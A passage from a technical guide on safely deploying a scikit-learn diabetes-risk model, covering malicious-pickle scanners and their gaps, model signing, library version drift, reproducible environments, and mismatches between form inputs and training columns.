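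The trained forest did worse on unfamiliar files. On PickleBall's collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. Picklescan caught 97.18% and passed 92.55%. ModelScan flagged every harmless file in the collection in this study, but only 16 of 252 when PickleBall's researchers tested it. The two teams probably used different versions or settings, and readers cannot tell which result their own installation would give.

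False alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. Suppose a team receives 1,000 models a year and five are malicious. At the error rates from its own test set, SafePickle would catch four or five of them and flag about 31 harmless models, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. People who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

SafePickle's code is proprietary, so a small team cannot install it. The researchers' most useful finding for scikit-learn users is a joblib file on Hugging Face whose imports looked like those of an ordinary scikit-learn model, but which ran an operating-system command when loaded. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, marked it as suspicious, but every other scanner on the site labelled it safe.

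### The state of picklescan, ModelScan and fickling

Picklescan's developers have been closing gaps quickly. piwheels' *picklescan* lists eight releases between 26 December 2025 and 2 March 2026, when version 1.0.4 came out. Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* counts 12 serious flaws in version 0.0.30, the version in the SafePickle comparison, and none in version 1.0.0 from January. The count of zero was little assurance, though. Two months later, GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) reported that version 1.0.3 did not block at least seven modules in Python's standard library that let a file run commands or code directly, so picklescan had been passing such files as clean.

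Protect AI's *ModelScan* scans scikit-learn models saved with pickle, joblib or cloudpickle. It lists support for only Python 3.9 to 3.12, so a team on a newer Python needs a separate installation of a supported version to run it.

Fickling offers both approaches. Its general safety check looks for known dangers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23875 · Pypi · Fickling* (2026) describes how in February this check rated some files as likely safe although they called functions that open network connections or handle files. Fickling's developers added the missing modules to the blocklist. The other mode uses an allowlist that Trail of Bits built from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, the allowlist caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test conditions were favourable because the clean files came from the same site as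 the files used to build the list, and the company made the malicious ones by adding hostile code to clean files. A scikit-learn model may well contain names that are not on the list, and the developer can add them with the `also_allow` option after checking them against the four conditions. Fickling is still in active development, with version 0.1.13 published on PyPI in November 2026.

A script that runs a scanner also has to read the result correctly. Both picklescan and ModelScan return 0 if they found nothing, 1 if they found a problem and 2 if the scan failed. ModelScan also returns 3 if it doesn't support the file. The script should continue only if the code is 0, because a script that rejects a model only on 1 would let through a file that crashed the scanner. The same confusion between a failed scan and a clean one put a "Safe" label on the skops exploit files. PyPI's *Standalone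 pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* describes a newer tool with a better default, which is to lower its verdict after an error or a timeout.

### Procedures for two kinds of team

A team that loads only its own models can rely mainly on origin:

1. The training script saves the pipeline with plain pickle and prints the file's SHA-256 hash.
2. A developer puts the hash in the web program's code, and a colleague reviews the change. If retraining is automatic, the job signs the file and its version number instead, and the servers hold only the public key.
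3. At start-up, the service reads the file once, verifies the bytes and passes them to an unpickler with an allowlist.
4. If either check fails, the service does not start. Someone finds out why before changing the hash or the list.

A scanner is optional here. Protect AI recommends scanning after training and again before deployment, in case an attacker has altered the model at either point. A scan takes seconds and might catch a crude attack on the training machine that a signature would miss.

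For a team that must accept other people's models, proof of origin is not enough, and no scanner can make up the difference:

1. Ask for something other than a pickle. The sender of a logistic regression can supply its coefficients as JSON, and most other scikit-learn models will convert to ONNX. The teaching site that compares students' accuracy may not need models at all, because students could upload their predictions as a table.
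2. If only a pickle is available, record its hash and run at least two scanners on it. Reject the file unless both return 0, and don't treat a clean result as permission to load it on the server.
3. List the names it imports and compare them with an allowlist for that type of model. A person reviews every new name.
4. Load it through the restricted unpickler on a disposable machine with no network access, passwords or health data, and convert it there to JSON or ONNX.
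5. Copy only the converted file off that machine, test its predictions on cases with known answers, and then sign it. The production server accepts only signed files in the new format.

The signing key must never be on the disposable machine. If the pickle runs hostile code there, the attacker can alter the converted model and, with the key, could also sign the altered version.

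## Keeping the training and serving software the same

A verified model file can still fail, or give a different answer, if the server's software differs from the software used to train the model. This difference, known as version drift, can appear without any change to the developer's code, for example when someone rebuilds the server and `pip install scikit-learn` fetches a newer release.

### Why the file depends on the library version

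The attributes in a model file match the code installed on the server only if the training and server versions of the library use the same attributes with the same meanings. The scikit-learn developers are careful about changing the public interface (the documented names and settings), but they may change private attributes and functions in any release.

The diabetes model uses `LogisticRegression`, which used to have a setting called `multi_class`. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* lists the setting as deprecated since version 1.5 and due for removal in 1.8. Older releases read it when they calculate probabilities. If the model is saved with a release that no longer has the setting, a server with an older release would probably load the file and then fail at `predict_proba`.

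Python's documentation suggests storing a version number in objects that must last through many versions of a class, so that `__setstate__` can convert old attributes to the new layout. scikit-learn stores the number, as the `_sklearn_version` entry in the scaler's opcode listing, but has no general system for converting old models. In a 2017 discussion reposted as Lightrun's *longevity of models*, a maintainer wrote that everyone wanted such a system but nobody had proposed one that the project could maintain. The maintainer added that keeping trained models in separate classes from estimators would have helped, but it was too late to change that.

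### Failures while the file loads

scikit-learn stores a decision tree as an array with one record for each node. Version 1.3 added support for missing values, and with it a new field that records whether a missing value goes left. Each record grew from 56 to 64 bytes. In *Error in streamlit app*, a user loads a tree from version 1.2.2 on a server with version 1.3.1. The log shows a version warning and then an error, because the saved array has the old layout. Stopping is the right outcome here, since code that read the old records as if they were new ones could take numbers from the wrong positions. Newer source code adds another field and brings each record to 96 bytes, so trees saved with the 64-byte layout may one day fail in the same way.

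A missing private class also stops the file from loading. The developer in *How can I to troubleshoot AttributeError"Can't get attribute '_RemainderColsList'* had saved a pipeline for predicting crop yields, but the server's scikit-learn had no `_RemainderColsList` class. The developer had never used the class directly, but `ColumnTransformer` uses it internally, so the version of the diabetes pipeline with a `ColumnTransformer` could have the same problem.

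Other libraries can cause loading errors too. NumPy 2 renamed its private module `numpy.core` to `numpy._core`, and pickled arrays contain the module's name. In *the python environment while loading pkl data*, imx (2025) reported the error "No module named 'numpy._core'" under NumPy 1.24.4. Another user had solved the same problem by installing NumPy 1.26.4.

NumPy 1.26.1 can read some pickles made under NumPy 2 because it added stand-in modules under the new names. NumPy 2 also kept stand-ins under the old names so that it could read older files. But the code change for 1.26.1, NumPy's *MAINT*, adds stand-ins for only six modules, and `numpy._core.numeric` is not one of them. The scaler's listing uses that module because protocol 5 stores arrays through its `_frombuffer` function. A protocol 5 model made under NumPy 2 would therefore probably fail under NumPy 1.26.1, but the same model saved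 with protocol 4 should get past this step.

### Failures at the first prediction

A model file can load without error and still fail at prediction. The user in *Not able to resolve this error* could load a decision tree, but each prediction failed because the tree had no `monotonic_cst` attribute. scikit-learn introduced that attribute for trees in version 1.4. The user had tried listing 1.3.0 and 1.3.2 in the required packages, without success. Version 1.3 does not use the attribute, so the server was probably still running a newer version. Having the program print the scikit-learn version it is using can reveal this kind of mismatch.

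Lightrun's repost describes a gradient-boosting model from scikit-learn 0.18.1 that loaded under 0.19.1 with a warning but lacked the attribute `n_features_`. In *SimpleImputer object has no attribute _fit_dtype*, Jakob describes a similar error in production with `SimpleImputer`, the class that fills in missing values in the diabetes data.

With this kind of fault, the web program starts normally and the form appears, so a monitoring tool that only checks whether the page opens would report no problem. The first visitor to submit the form would get an error page.

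### A warning, or no sign at all

A model saved under one version of scikit-learn often loads and makes predictions under another, leaving only a warning in the log. One user had a tree from version 1.1.2 running under 1.2.2 because the project accepted any version from 1 up to 2, and asked the mailing list whether that range was too loose. Lemaître (2023), in *version warning*, replied for the scikit-learn team that the safest choice was to match all three numbers in the version. Patch releases, which change only the last number, contain only bug fixes, but a fix may change a private function. The advice applies whether the server's version is older or newer than the one used in training.

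HugoCS2002 posted the same warning in *Error* for a logistic regression moved from scikit-learn 1.1.3 to 1.2.2. Neither user reported a wrong prediction. The warning means that nobody supports this combination of versions, though the model may still work.

The most dangerous result for a health form is a prediction that changes without raising an error. *Model trained in 0.17 gives entirely different results in 0.15* (Yu, 2016) describes the clearest documented case. Yu's team trained support vector machines, a type of classifier, on their laptops under scikit-learn 0.17 and loaded them on a cluster with version 0.15. The older version swapped the two answers, so the probability of a "yes" for the same test case was 97.3% on the laptop and 2.7% on the cluster. A scikit-learn developer replied that the project didn't guarantee compatibility across versions and opened an issue about adding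 a warning. The exchange doesn't identify the cause. A similar swap in the diabetes service would turn the woman's 72% into 28%.

Comparable reports for recent releases are hard to find. That is only mildly reassuring, because people don't notice a silent change unless they compare predictions. The changelogs show that such changes remain possible:

- scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) corrects how `BayesianRidge` calculates the uncertainty of a prediction. If an older model loads under 1.9, its stated uncertainty may change although its coefficients have not.
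- The same release changes the calculation in `PowerTransformer`, a preparation step that makes skewed columns more symmetrical. Results can differ in numerical edge cases.
- scikit-learn's *Version 0.20* describes a fix for a `ColumnTransformer` that could silently pass on the wrong columns. Anyone who had deployed an affected pipeline would have seen its predictions change, for the better, after the upgrade.
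- NumPy 2.0.0 can give less precise results when a calculation mixes number types, and some of its sorting functions may return slightly different results from version 1.26.

These entries document changes in the code. They don't show that any particular service gave someone a wrong answer.

### What the version warning compares

Since version 1.3, scikit-learn has had a separate class for this warning, `InconsistentVersionWarning`. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.exceptions.InconsistentVersionWarning*, it includes the name of the estimator, the scikit-learn version used to save it and the version now installed.

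scikit-learn's version check doesn't compare the versions of Python, NumPy, SciPy (a scientific computing library that scikit-learn uses) or the developer's own `diabetes_prep` package. If only NumPy has changed since training, no warning appears. In *Can't upload a model*, for instance, a gradient-boosting model failed to load because NumPy did not recognise the random-number generator stored in the file, which matching scikit-learn versions alone would not have prevented.

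By default, Python prints the warning and carries on. The service can turn it into an error:

```python
import warnings
from sklearn.exceptions import InconsistentVersionWarning

with warnings.catch_warnings():
    warnings.simplefilter("error", InconsistentVersionWarning)
    pipeline = ModelUnpickler(io.BytesIO(data)).load()
```

If the versions differ, loading fails with an error that gives both version numbers, and the program doesn't start. The filter has to come before the line that loads the model. Many scripts, including the one for crop yields, contain `warnings.filterwarnings("ignore")` to keep the screen tidy, which would hide the version warning. The code above still works in such a program, because Python gives priority to the filter added last.

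### Locking the packages and sharing one image

Writing `scikit-learn==1.8.0` in the requirements list fixes the version of scikit-learn but not those of the packages it depends on. IBM's *Getting an error running a demo python extension output node* describes the reverse problem, in which installing scikit-learn updated NumPy and broke other code that needed the older version.

The remedy is a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. The answer to Jakob's question recommends a simple way to make one:

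```text
pip list --format=freeze > requirements.txt
```

The developer runs this in the training environment and installs from the resulting file on the server. Starting from a clean environment is best, because otherwise the list will include every notebook tool on the laptop. scikit-learn's guide also mentions tools such as Poetry, conda-lock and pixi, which can work out and record the complete set of versions.

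A list of Python packages doesn't fix the version of Python or the system libraries. A container image does, because it bundles an operating system's files, Python and the packages into one unit that runs the same way on different computers. Docker is the best-known tool for building images. It follows a short recipe:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.13.9-slim@sha256:...
WORKDIR /app
COPY requirements.txt .
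RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
COPY src/ .
```

The developer builds this image once, runs `python train.py` in it to make the model, and runs `gunicorn app:app` in the same image to serve the model. The developer keeps the training data folder outside `src/` and attaches it only for training. Otherwise, anyone who got the image would also get the health records.

Training and serving images with the same label can contain different versions of scikit-learn. In *Cannot unpickle model from Model Registry when trying to make predictions*, a user of Google's cloud service chose Google's ready-made images for training and serving, both labelled `sklearn-cpu.1-0:latest`. The training image had scikit-learn 1.0.2 and the serving image had 1.0, and the model would not load. A label such as `latest` can also point to a different image later. The long `sha256` value in the recipe's first line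 identifies one exact image.

If training and serving share an image, the server gets packages that only training needs, such as pandas, and each extra package is another possible source of security flaws. For a small service this seems a reasonable trade-off, because the alternative is to keep two lists of versions matched by hand.

scikit-learn expects saved models to work across operating systems and types of processor, with a few exceptions, as long as the software versions match. The developer can therefore train on a laptop and serve from a rented machine. An ONNX file would loosen the dependence further, since the server then needs no scikit-learn at all.

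### The manifest

A year later, somebody may need to know which software, data and code produced `diabetes.pkl`. scikit-learn recommends keeping four things with a saved model: a reference to an unchanging copy of the training data, the source code, the versions of scikit-learn and its dependencies, and the cross-validation score. To calculate that score, the training script divides the data into, say, ten parts. It trains a model on nine parts and tests it on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been used for testing once, and averages the ten results.

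A manifest puts this information in a small file, together with the model's hash. The values here are illustrative:

```json
{
  "model": {"file": "diabetes.pkl", "sha256": "..."},
  "python": "3.13.9",
  "packages": {
    "scikit-learn": "1.8.0",
    "numpy": "2.3.5",
    "scipy": "1.16.3",
    "joblib": "1.5.3",
    "diabetes-prep": "1.0.0"
  },
  "image": "sha256:...",
  "data": {"file": "diabetes.csv", "rows": 768, "sha256": "..."},
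  "code_revision": "...",
  "cross_validation": {"folds": 10, "accuracy": 0.77}
}
```

The code revision is the identifier that a version-control system such as Git gives each saved state of a project. The hash of the data matters because the contents of a file called `diabetes.csv` may change while its name stays the same. If a colleague replaces its zeros with medians, a model trained on it next year will differ even if the software is the same.

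The manifest can also do what `InconsistentVersionWarning` doesn't. At start-up, before it loads the model, the program compares the recorded versions with the installed ones:

```python
import json
import platform
from importlib.metadata import version
from pathlib import Path

manifest = json.loads(Path("manifest.json").read_text())
installed = {name: version(name) for name in manifest["packages"]}

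if installed != manifest["packages"]:
    raise RuntimeError(f"packages differ from training: {installed}")
if platform.python_version() != manifest["python"]:
    raise RuntimeError("Python differs from training")
```

Like the model's hash, the manifest belongs with the reviewed code or under the training job's signature.

The hash identifies one file, and training the same model again may produce a different hash. A scikit-learn developer found that in versions 1.3.0 and 1.3.1, even saving the same decision tree twice could produce different bytes, because the pickle included leftover contents of the computer's memory. Showing that a retrained model behaves like the old one requires comparing their predictions.

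### Reference cases at start-up

Reference cases are a fixed set of inputs stored with the predictions the model gave just after training. The service runs the model on these inputs each time it starts. If the loaded model is missing an attribute, the error appears at start-up instead of when a visitor submits the form. If a prediction has changed, the service can exit before it accepts any requests.

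For the diabetes model, 200 cases could consist of:

- 120 rows picked at random from the public table;
- the 40 rows with predicted probabilities closest to 50%, where a small change is most likely to alter the classification;
- 40 made-up rows with unusual values, such as the highest age in the table or a zero in each column that allows one.

A hospital with private training data should use made-up rows throughout, because this file sits on the web server.

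The training script saves the 200 rows and their probabilities in `reference_cases.csv`. After loading the model, the service checks them:

```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

cases = pd.read_csv("reference_cases.csv")
stored = cases.pop("probability").to_numpy()
now = pipeline.predict_proba(cases)[:, 1]

largest = np.abs(now - stored).max()
changed = ((now >= 0.5) != (stored >= 0.5)).sum()
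if not largest <= 0.000001 or changed > 0:
    raise RuntimeError(f"largest difference {largest}, {changed} changed")
```

The tolerance is one millionth. With the same model and the same software, the probabilities should agree to about 15 decimal places, but a different processor may round the last digits differently. A millionth is much larger than those rounding differences and far too small for a visitor to notice. The condition uses `not largest <= 0.000001` instead of `largest > 0.000001` so that it also catches a prediction that is not a number, for which both comparisons are false.

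The swap that Yu described would fail this test, because the woman's probability would shift by 0.44 and nearly every case would change classification.

A random sample can miss a change that affects few people. If a new version altered the prediction for one visitor in 100, and visitors resembled the women in the table, the chance that 120 random rows would include no affected case is

0.99^120 ≈ 0.30

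or 30%. For a change that affects one visitor in 1,000, the chance is 89%. This matters most for decision trees, where a fault may affect a single branch, so a developer who uses a tree should add at least one case for each branch. In a logistic regression, a changed coefficient alters the result for almost everyone with a value other than zero in that column, and 200 cases are more than enough.

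These cases go straight to the pipeline, so they test the model and its software but not whether the web program puts the form's values in the right columns.

### Installing security fixes without changing the predictions

Freezing every version keeps the predictions stable but leaves every known flaw in the software unfixed. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) writes in *sklearn-migrator* that teams either upgrade and risk breaking their models or stay on old versions and accumulate security problems.

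Some of those problems are in the machine-learning libraries. scikit-learn's *Version 0.17* (2016) reports an update to joblib, then part of scikit-learn, to fix a bug that could silently produce wrong results with more than 1 MB of data. The leftover memory in tree files was also a privacy risk, because the training computer's memory may contain health records. scikit-learn fixed this in version 1.3.2, but a team that had frozen its software at 1.3.1 would have kept publishing such files.

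Many urgent fixes don't affect the model. If the flaw is in Flask, gunicorn or the operating system, the developer can update it and rebuild the image without changing the packages listed in the manifest. The model file stays the same, and the model's outputs for the 200 cases must still agree to within a millionth. If they do, the new image can go out the same day, with its identifier recorded in the manifest.

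A fix in Python, NumPy, SciPy or scikit-learn calls for a new model. It is easier to do this on a schedule, perhaps every three months, than for the first time in an emergency:

1. Update the lock file and build a new image.
2. Retrain in that image with the same data and, as far as possible, the same code. If the data changed too, nobody could tell which change had altered the predictions.
3. Check that the cross-validation score is in the same range as before, and compare the new model with the old one on the 200 cases.
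4. Release the model with a new manifest and new stored predictions, and keep the old image and model in case the team has to go back.

The tolerance in step 3 has to be wider than at start-up, because retraining can change the coefficients slightly. A reasonable limit is 0.01, or one percentage point, since the form shows whole percentages and a smaller difference can move the displayed figure by one point at most. The team also needs a rule for classifications. It might stop the release if more than two of the 200 cases cross 50%, and have a person look at any that do. Suppose an upgrade gives these results:

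| Difference between old and new probability | Cases |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001, same classification | 196 |
| 0.001 to 0.01, same classification | 3 |
| 0.006, from 0.497 to 0.503 | 1 |
| Above 0.01 | 0 |

All 200 cases are within the tolerance, but one has crossed 50%, so a person reviews it. The diabetes form would show "50%" both before and after the upgrade, so the reviewer can accept the change. A good reason to show the probability is that a page telling visitors only whether they have diabetes would change this woman's result from "no" to "yes".

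The comparison will sometimes reveal a change that affects the training code. For example, the development version of scikit-learn deprecates the `C` setting in `LogisticRegression` and replaces it with `alpha`. The training script's `C=1e6` appears to be equivalent to `alpha=1e-6`. A developer who deletes `C` without setting `alpha` would restore the default penalty on large coefficients, which would slightly change the predictions for nearly everyone.

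An upgrade can also remove an error that people rely on. In *Error Discrepancy Between scikit-learn Versions*, rohan472000 found that a random forest raised an error on missing values on one computer and accepted them on another, and the title mentions versions 1.2.1 and 1.4.2. If a service depended on that error to reject blank fields, the upgrade would make it give predictions for incomplete forms. The reference cases should therefore include a few inputs that the service must reject, and the script tests these separately.

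Delaying upgrades for a long time makes them harder. NumPy (2026) dropped support for Python 3.11 in version 2.5.0, released in June. A team still on Python 3.11 has to upgrade Python before it can install that release, and then must test both changes at once.

Because the diabetes model trains in seconds, retraining it for every scikit-learn release is better than retraining only when its predictions change. In the mailing-list thread *[ANN] Scikit-learn 0.20.0*, a user describes comparing the old and new predictions after each upgrade and refitting only the models with serious discrepancies. A developer asks why the team doesn't retrain for every release if retraining is no problem. The user's method leaves the other models running on a different version of scikit-learn from the one that trained them, which scikit-learn doesn't support, and it can find only the differences that the test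 cases reveal.

Retraining is impossible if the training data is gone, and regulators may not allow a changed model. Valdes Gonzalez wrote sklearn-migrator for these situations. It copies a fitted estimator's attributes into JSON-compatible data and rebuilds the estimator under another scikit-learn version. Its automated tests move 21 kinds of model between every pairing of 32 versions, from 0.21.3 to 1.7.2, for a total of 21,504 runs. Each run must reproduce the original outputs to within 0.01.

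This covers many versions but tests each kind of model only thinly, with one configuration and made-up data. The tool did not yet support pipelines or preparation steps when the paper appeared in May 2026. It could move the logistic regression from the diabetes pipeline, but the developer would have to rebuild the scaler by hand, so copying the coefficients into `diabetes.json` is simpler.

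## Turning form fields into the columns the model expects

A prediction can be wrong even when the model file and the software are right, because the web program may build the visitor's row differently from the training rows. The row must have the same columns in the same order, with the same units and coding. A mismatch is called training-serving skew.

*Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) names two common sources of skew between training and serving. One is training data that contains information from after the moment of prediction. The other is using separate code to prepare data for training and for serving. The tutorial-style diabetes service has this second problem, because its training script reads a table with named columns while its web program builds a list of numbers without column names.

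### Google's shared schema

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's engineers dealt with this problem. Their solution checked several petabytes of data a day for more than 700 machine-learning systems, according to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*.

In one real case, a model was retrained every day on the previous day's queries. A program that supplied one of its columns began to fail on some requests and returned the error code −1. The column held whole numbers, so −1 looked like ordinary data. The model trained on it the next day. Nothing crashed, but predictions for the affected requests got worse.

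Google addressed this with a schema that describes each column, including whether it must be present and which values it may take. Software drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers correct it and review changes as they would review code. The system also logs samples of the serving data and compares them, column by column, with the training data for the same cases.

A further check compares how often each value occurs in training and in serving. Google's teams found the standard statistical measures hard to interpret, so they used the largest change in the share of any single value. In the diabetes data, 0.65% of the women have a glucose value of zero. If a tenth of visitors left the glucose box blank and the program wrote zero, that share would be more than nine percentage points higher in serving than in training, and the alert would list zero as the value whose share changed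 most.

Large companies still struggle with skew. *USDB* (2026), a paper on ByteDance's recommendation systems, describes models that frequently improve in tests on stored data but then do worse with live users. It identifies inconsistent inputs as a primary cause, though it doesn't report how often this happens.

Nobody seems to have counted such errors in small web services. The closest measurement comes from Meijer, Ohl and colleagues (2026), who ran an automatic checker on 5,563 notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle in *Are We Lost in the Woods?*. It flagged 472 cases where the code prepared the training and test data differently. They checked at most five of these by hand, and 60% were real. If that rate held for the rest, about one real fault would occur for every 20 notebooks, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate, and most notebooks never become live services.

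### Columns in the wrong order

Swapping the woman's glucose and blood pressure values cut her predicted risk from 72% to 6% and raised no error. scikit-learn has had a check for this kind of swap since version 1.0, but the tutorial code mostly bypasses it.

When a developer fits an estimator to a pandas table, scikit-learn stores the column names in an attribute called `feature_names_in_`, provided that all the names are text. It compares them with the names in any table it receives later. What happens next depends on how the program passes the data, as scikit-learn's *base.py* shows:

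| Data at prediction | Result for an estimator fitted to a named table |
|---|---|
| Named table, same names and order | Prediction |
| Named table, wrong names or wrong order | Error |
| Bare list or array, right number of columns | Warning, then a prediction |
| Bare list or array, wrong number of columns | Error |

The tutorial's `predict_proba([row])` passes a bare list, so scikit-learn logs the same warning whether the values are in the right order or swapped, and it raises no error. If the developer also trained on a bare array, as in the freeCodeCamp tutorial, there is no warning.

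The check on the number of values catches one common form mistake. A browser doesn't send an unticked checkbox, so a form with a yes-or-no box sends one value too few whenever the answer is no. scikit-learn then stops with an error instead of shifting the later values by one column.

A developer can also disable the name check by accident, as in the pipeline that starts with `FunctionTransformer(zeros_to_missing)`. By default, `FunctionTransformer` doesn't check its input, and the function returns a bare array, so the later steps receive no column names. A table with its columns in the wrong order would pass through without an error. Setting `validate=True` on that step restores the check. Developers who write their own estimator class can get the same check by calling scikit-learn's `validate_data`, available since version 1.6.

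LightGBM, a library for combining decision trees, checks that a table's columns match the training data only if the developer sets `validate_features=True`. In *LightGBM predict on Pandas DataFrame*, Płoński (2025) trained a LightGBM model and then reversed the order of the columns in a table with named columns. The prediction for the first test row changed from 1.07 to 5.35, with no error. A scikit-learn random forest raised an error on the same table.

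No library can detect whether a column name is attached to the wrong value, so a program that assigns names by position, as in the Educative tutorial, can mislabel values and still pass every check. To prevent this, the program has to take each value from the form by its field name.

### A scaler fitted to a single visitor

Some developers save only the logistic regression and create a new `StandardScaler` in the web program. Calling `transform` on the new scaler raises an error because it hasn't been fitted to any data. Replacing `transform` with `fit_transform`, which the training script uses, removes the error but makes every prediction invalid.

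`fit_transform` learns the mean and spread from the data it receives, which is now one row. The mean of a single glucose reading of 148 is 148, and the spread is zero. scikit-learn replaces a spread of zero with 1 to avoid dividing by zero, so the scaled value is

(148 − 148) / 1 = 0

The same happens in all eight columns, whatever the visitor typed. With eight zeros, only the model's constant is left. For the scaled diabetes data it is −0.87, so everyone gets a risk of

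p = 1 / (1 + e^0.87) ≈ 0.30

Leaving out the scaler is just as bad. The fitted model multiplies scaled glucose by about 1.12, so an unscaled reading of 148 adds 166 to the score. The table compares the woman from the running example with the next woman in the file, who is 31 and has a glucose reading of 85.

| How the service scales the row | Woman aged 50 | Woman aged 31 |
|---|---|---|
| With the means and spreads from training | 72% | 5% |
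| With a scaler fitted to the submitted row | About 30% | About 30% |
| Not at all | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tries the form twice with different values will notice either fault. The 30% is more dangerous because it looks believable, so a single trial might not raise suspicion.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* shows the effect of a missing scaler on made-up data, where the mean squared error rises from 0.90 to 62.80. A scaler from the wrong training run causes a smaller error that is harder to see. In *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a study of starlight, AI agents evaluated a model with the wrong scaler files and got an average error of about 0.024. With the files from training, the error was 0.0037. The agents found the mistake only because the result looked poor and they compared the two set-ups. Saving the scaler and the model together in one pipeline leaves no separate file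 to mix up.

### Categories with different codes

The Pima table contains only numbers, but many health forms include a question with a fixed set of answers. Suppose a hospital adds a question about smoking, with the answers "never", "former" and "current". The model accepts only numbers, so a preparation step has to encode the answers, and the service must encode them the same way.

scikit-learn's `LabelEncoder` sorts the different answers it finds and numbers them from zero. With "No" and "Yes" in the training data, "Yes" becomes 1. If the web program fits a new encoder to one submission, that submission contains only one answer, which always becomes 0. A visitor who types "Yes" therefore gets the code for "No". Meijer and colleagues illustrate this fault with an insurance notebook that encodes "Yes" as 1 in the training data and 0 in the validation data. (They attribute the change to the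 order in which the answers appear, but scikit-learn sorts them, so the two sets must have contained different answers.)

One-hot encoding gives each possible answer its own column, with a 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others. The pandas function `get_dummies` creates columns only for the answers in the data it receives. If a smoking question has three possible answers, a single visitor's form produces one smoking column instead of three, and scikit-learn rejects the row. scikit-learn's `OneHotEncoder` stores the answers from training, so it always produces all three columns.

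By default, the encoder raises an error when it receives an answer that wasn't in the training data, such as "ex-smoker", or "Current" with a capital letter. Many developers set `handle_unknown="ignore"` to keep the service running, and the encoder then writes zero in all three columns. If current smoking added 0.5 to the score, the woman's risk would be 81% with "current" and 72% with "Current". The default is safer for a health form, and a drop-down list with exactly the training answers prevents most of these errors.

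Codes can also change after release. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, connected a model to a hospital's live records to predict the results of a genetic test for blood cancers. They had carefully matched the live data to the training data, but the distributions still differed, and a software update during the study changed the names of medications. The model still scored 0.77 on live orders, compared with 0.76 on past ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. So a mismatch doesn't always do harm, but the team knew this only because they measured the model's performance on live orders. A logistic regression with eight inputs has fewer others to compensate when one of them is wrong.

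### Blank fields and the zeros in the Pima data

If a visitor leaves a box empty, the browser sends an empty string. `float("")` raises an error, and the visitor sees an error page. The quick fix is `float(text or 0)`, which turns a blank into a zero.

The Pima table already contains the same fault. *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) notes that the working file has no missing-value markers, only literal zeros. A living person cannot have a glucose level of zero, and *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models* points out that a body mass index of zero would mean weighing nothing.

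The table shows how many zeros each affected column contains and how a blank changes the woman's risk of 72%. The risks use the original coefficients, so only the entry changes.

| Column | Zeros among 768 women | Median of the recorded values | Risk if a blank becomes 0 | Risk if a blank becomes the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 5 (0.65%) | 117 | 1% | 47% |
| Blood pressure | 35 (4.6%) | 72 | 87% | 72% |
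| Skin fold | 227 (29.6%) | 29 | 72% | 72% |
| Insulin | 374 (48.7%) | 125 | 72% | 69% |
| Body mass index | 11 (1.4%) | 32.3 | 11% | 70% |

The percentages of zeros match those in *Medical-informed machine learning*. The count of 27 zeros for body mass index in *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* is probably an error, since that paper's other four counts agree.

If the form treats a blank glucose field as zero, the model will predict almost no risk for a woman who is actually at high risk. Filling in the median is much better, but the prediction can still be far off. Half the women in the data have glucose readings between about 99 and 140, and her predicted risk rises from 32% to 66% over that range. The form should therefore require a glucose value, though a blank skin fold field makes almost no difference.

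Filling in missing values is right only if training did the same, as the insulin row shows. The original model was trained on a table in which nearly half the women had a zero for insulin. Replacing her zero with 125 without retraining changes the result to 69%, because the service now treats the missing value differently from how the training script did. The developer has to put the medians in the pipeline before fitting it.

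Adding `SimpleImputer` to the pipeline isn't enough either. By default it replaces only NaN ("not a number"), Python's usual mark for a missing value. The file has none, so all 652 zeros would stay in place.

Much of the published work on these data fills in missing values according to the diagnosis, which a web form can't do because the diagnosis is what the model has to predict. *An Ensemble Approach for the Prediction of Diabetes Mellitus* replaces a missing glucose value with 140 if the woman has diabetes and 107 if she doesn't. *A Machine Learning Framework for Pathway-Driven Therapeutic Target Discovery in Metabolic Disorders* (2025) also calculates its medians by outcome. For the woman in the example, using 140 instead of 107 would raise her predicted risk from 38% to 66%. The method also leaks the diagnosis into the training data, because nearly half the women receive one of two insulin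 values depending on whether they have diabetes. High accuracy in such a study is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform behind a form.

*Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained a model on another dataset and tested it on the Pima women. It treated the zeros in the Pima data as missing, filled them with medians from the original training data, and scaled the columns with the original scaler's settings. A web service has to process each visitor's entries in the same way.

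More elaborate methods of filling in missing values can cause trouble in a live system. For a model of hospital readmissions, researchers used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values. *Development of Electronic Health Record–Based Prediction Models for 30-Day Readmission Risk* warns that a live system may not be able to do this and might need a simpler method. It is better to check whether the live system can run the chosen method before training the model.

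### One list of fields for training and serving

The developer can prevent most of these faults by defining the fields once and using that definition in both the training code and the web app. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes the same approach in a system that ranks job candidates, where training and serving share one versioned configuration.

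Before writing the list, the developer should ask whether visitors can supply each value. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* reports that the diagnoses in the research data mostly came from professional coders after the patient had left, so the live model had to omit that column. The diabetes form has a similar problem with the pedigree function, a score that researchers calculated from diabetes among relatives. Hardly anyone knows their own score, which might be a number like 0.627. A public form should either calculate it from questions about the family or use a model trained without it.

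For a clinic whose staff can look up all eight values, the list could go in the `diabetes_prep` package, which both machines already have:

```python
import math
import pandas as pd

FIELDS = {      # column: (label on the form, may be blank)
    "Pregnancies": ("Number of pregnancies", False),
    "Glucose": ("Glucose two hours after sugar drink (mg/dL)", False),
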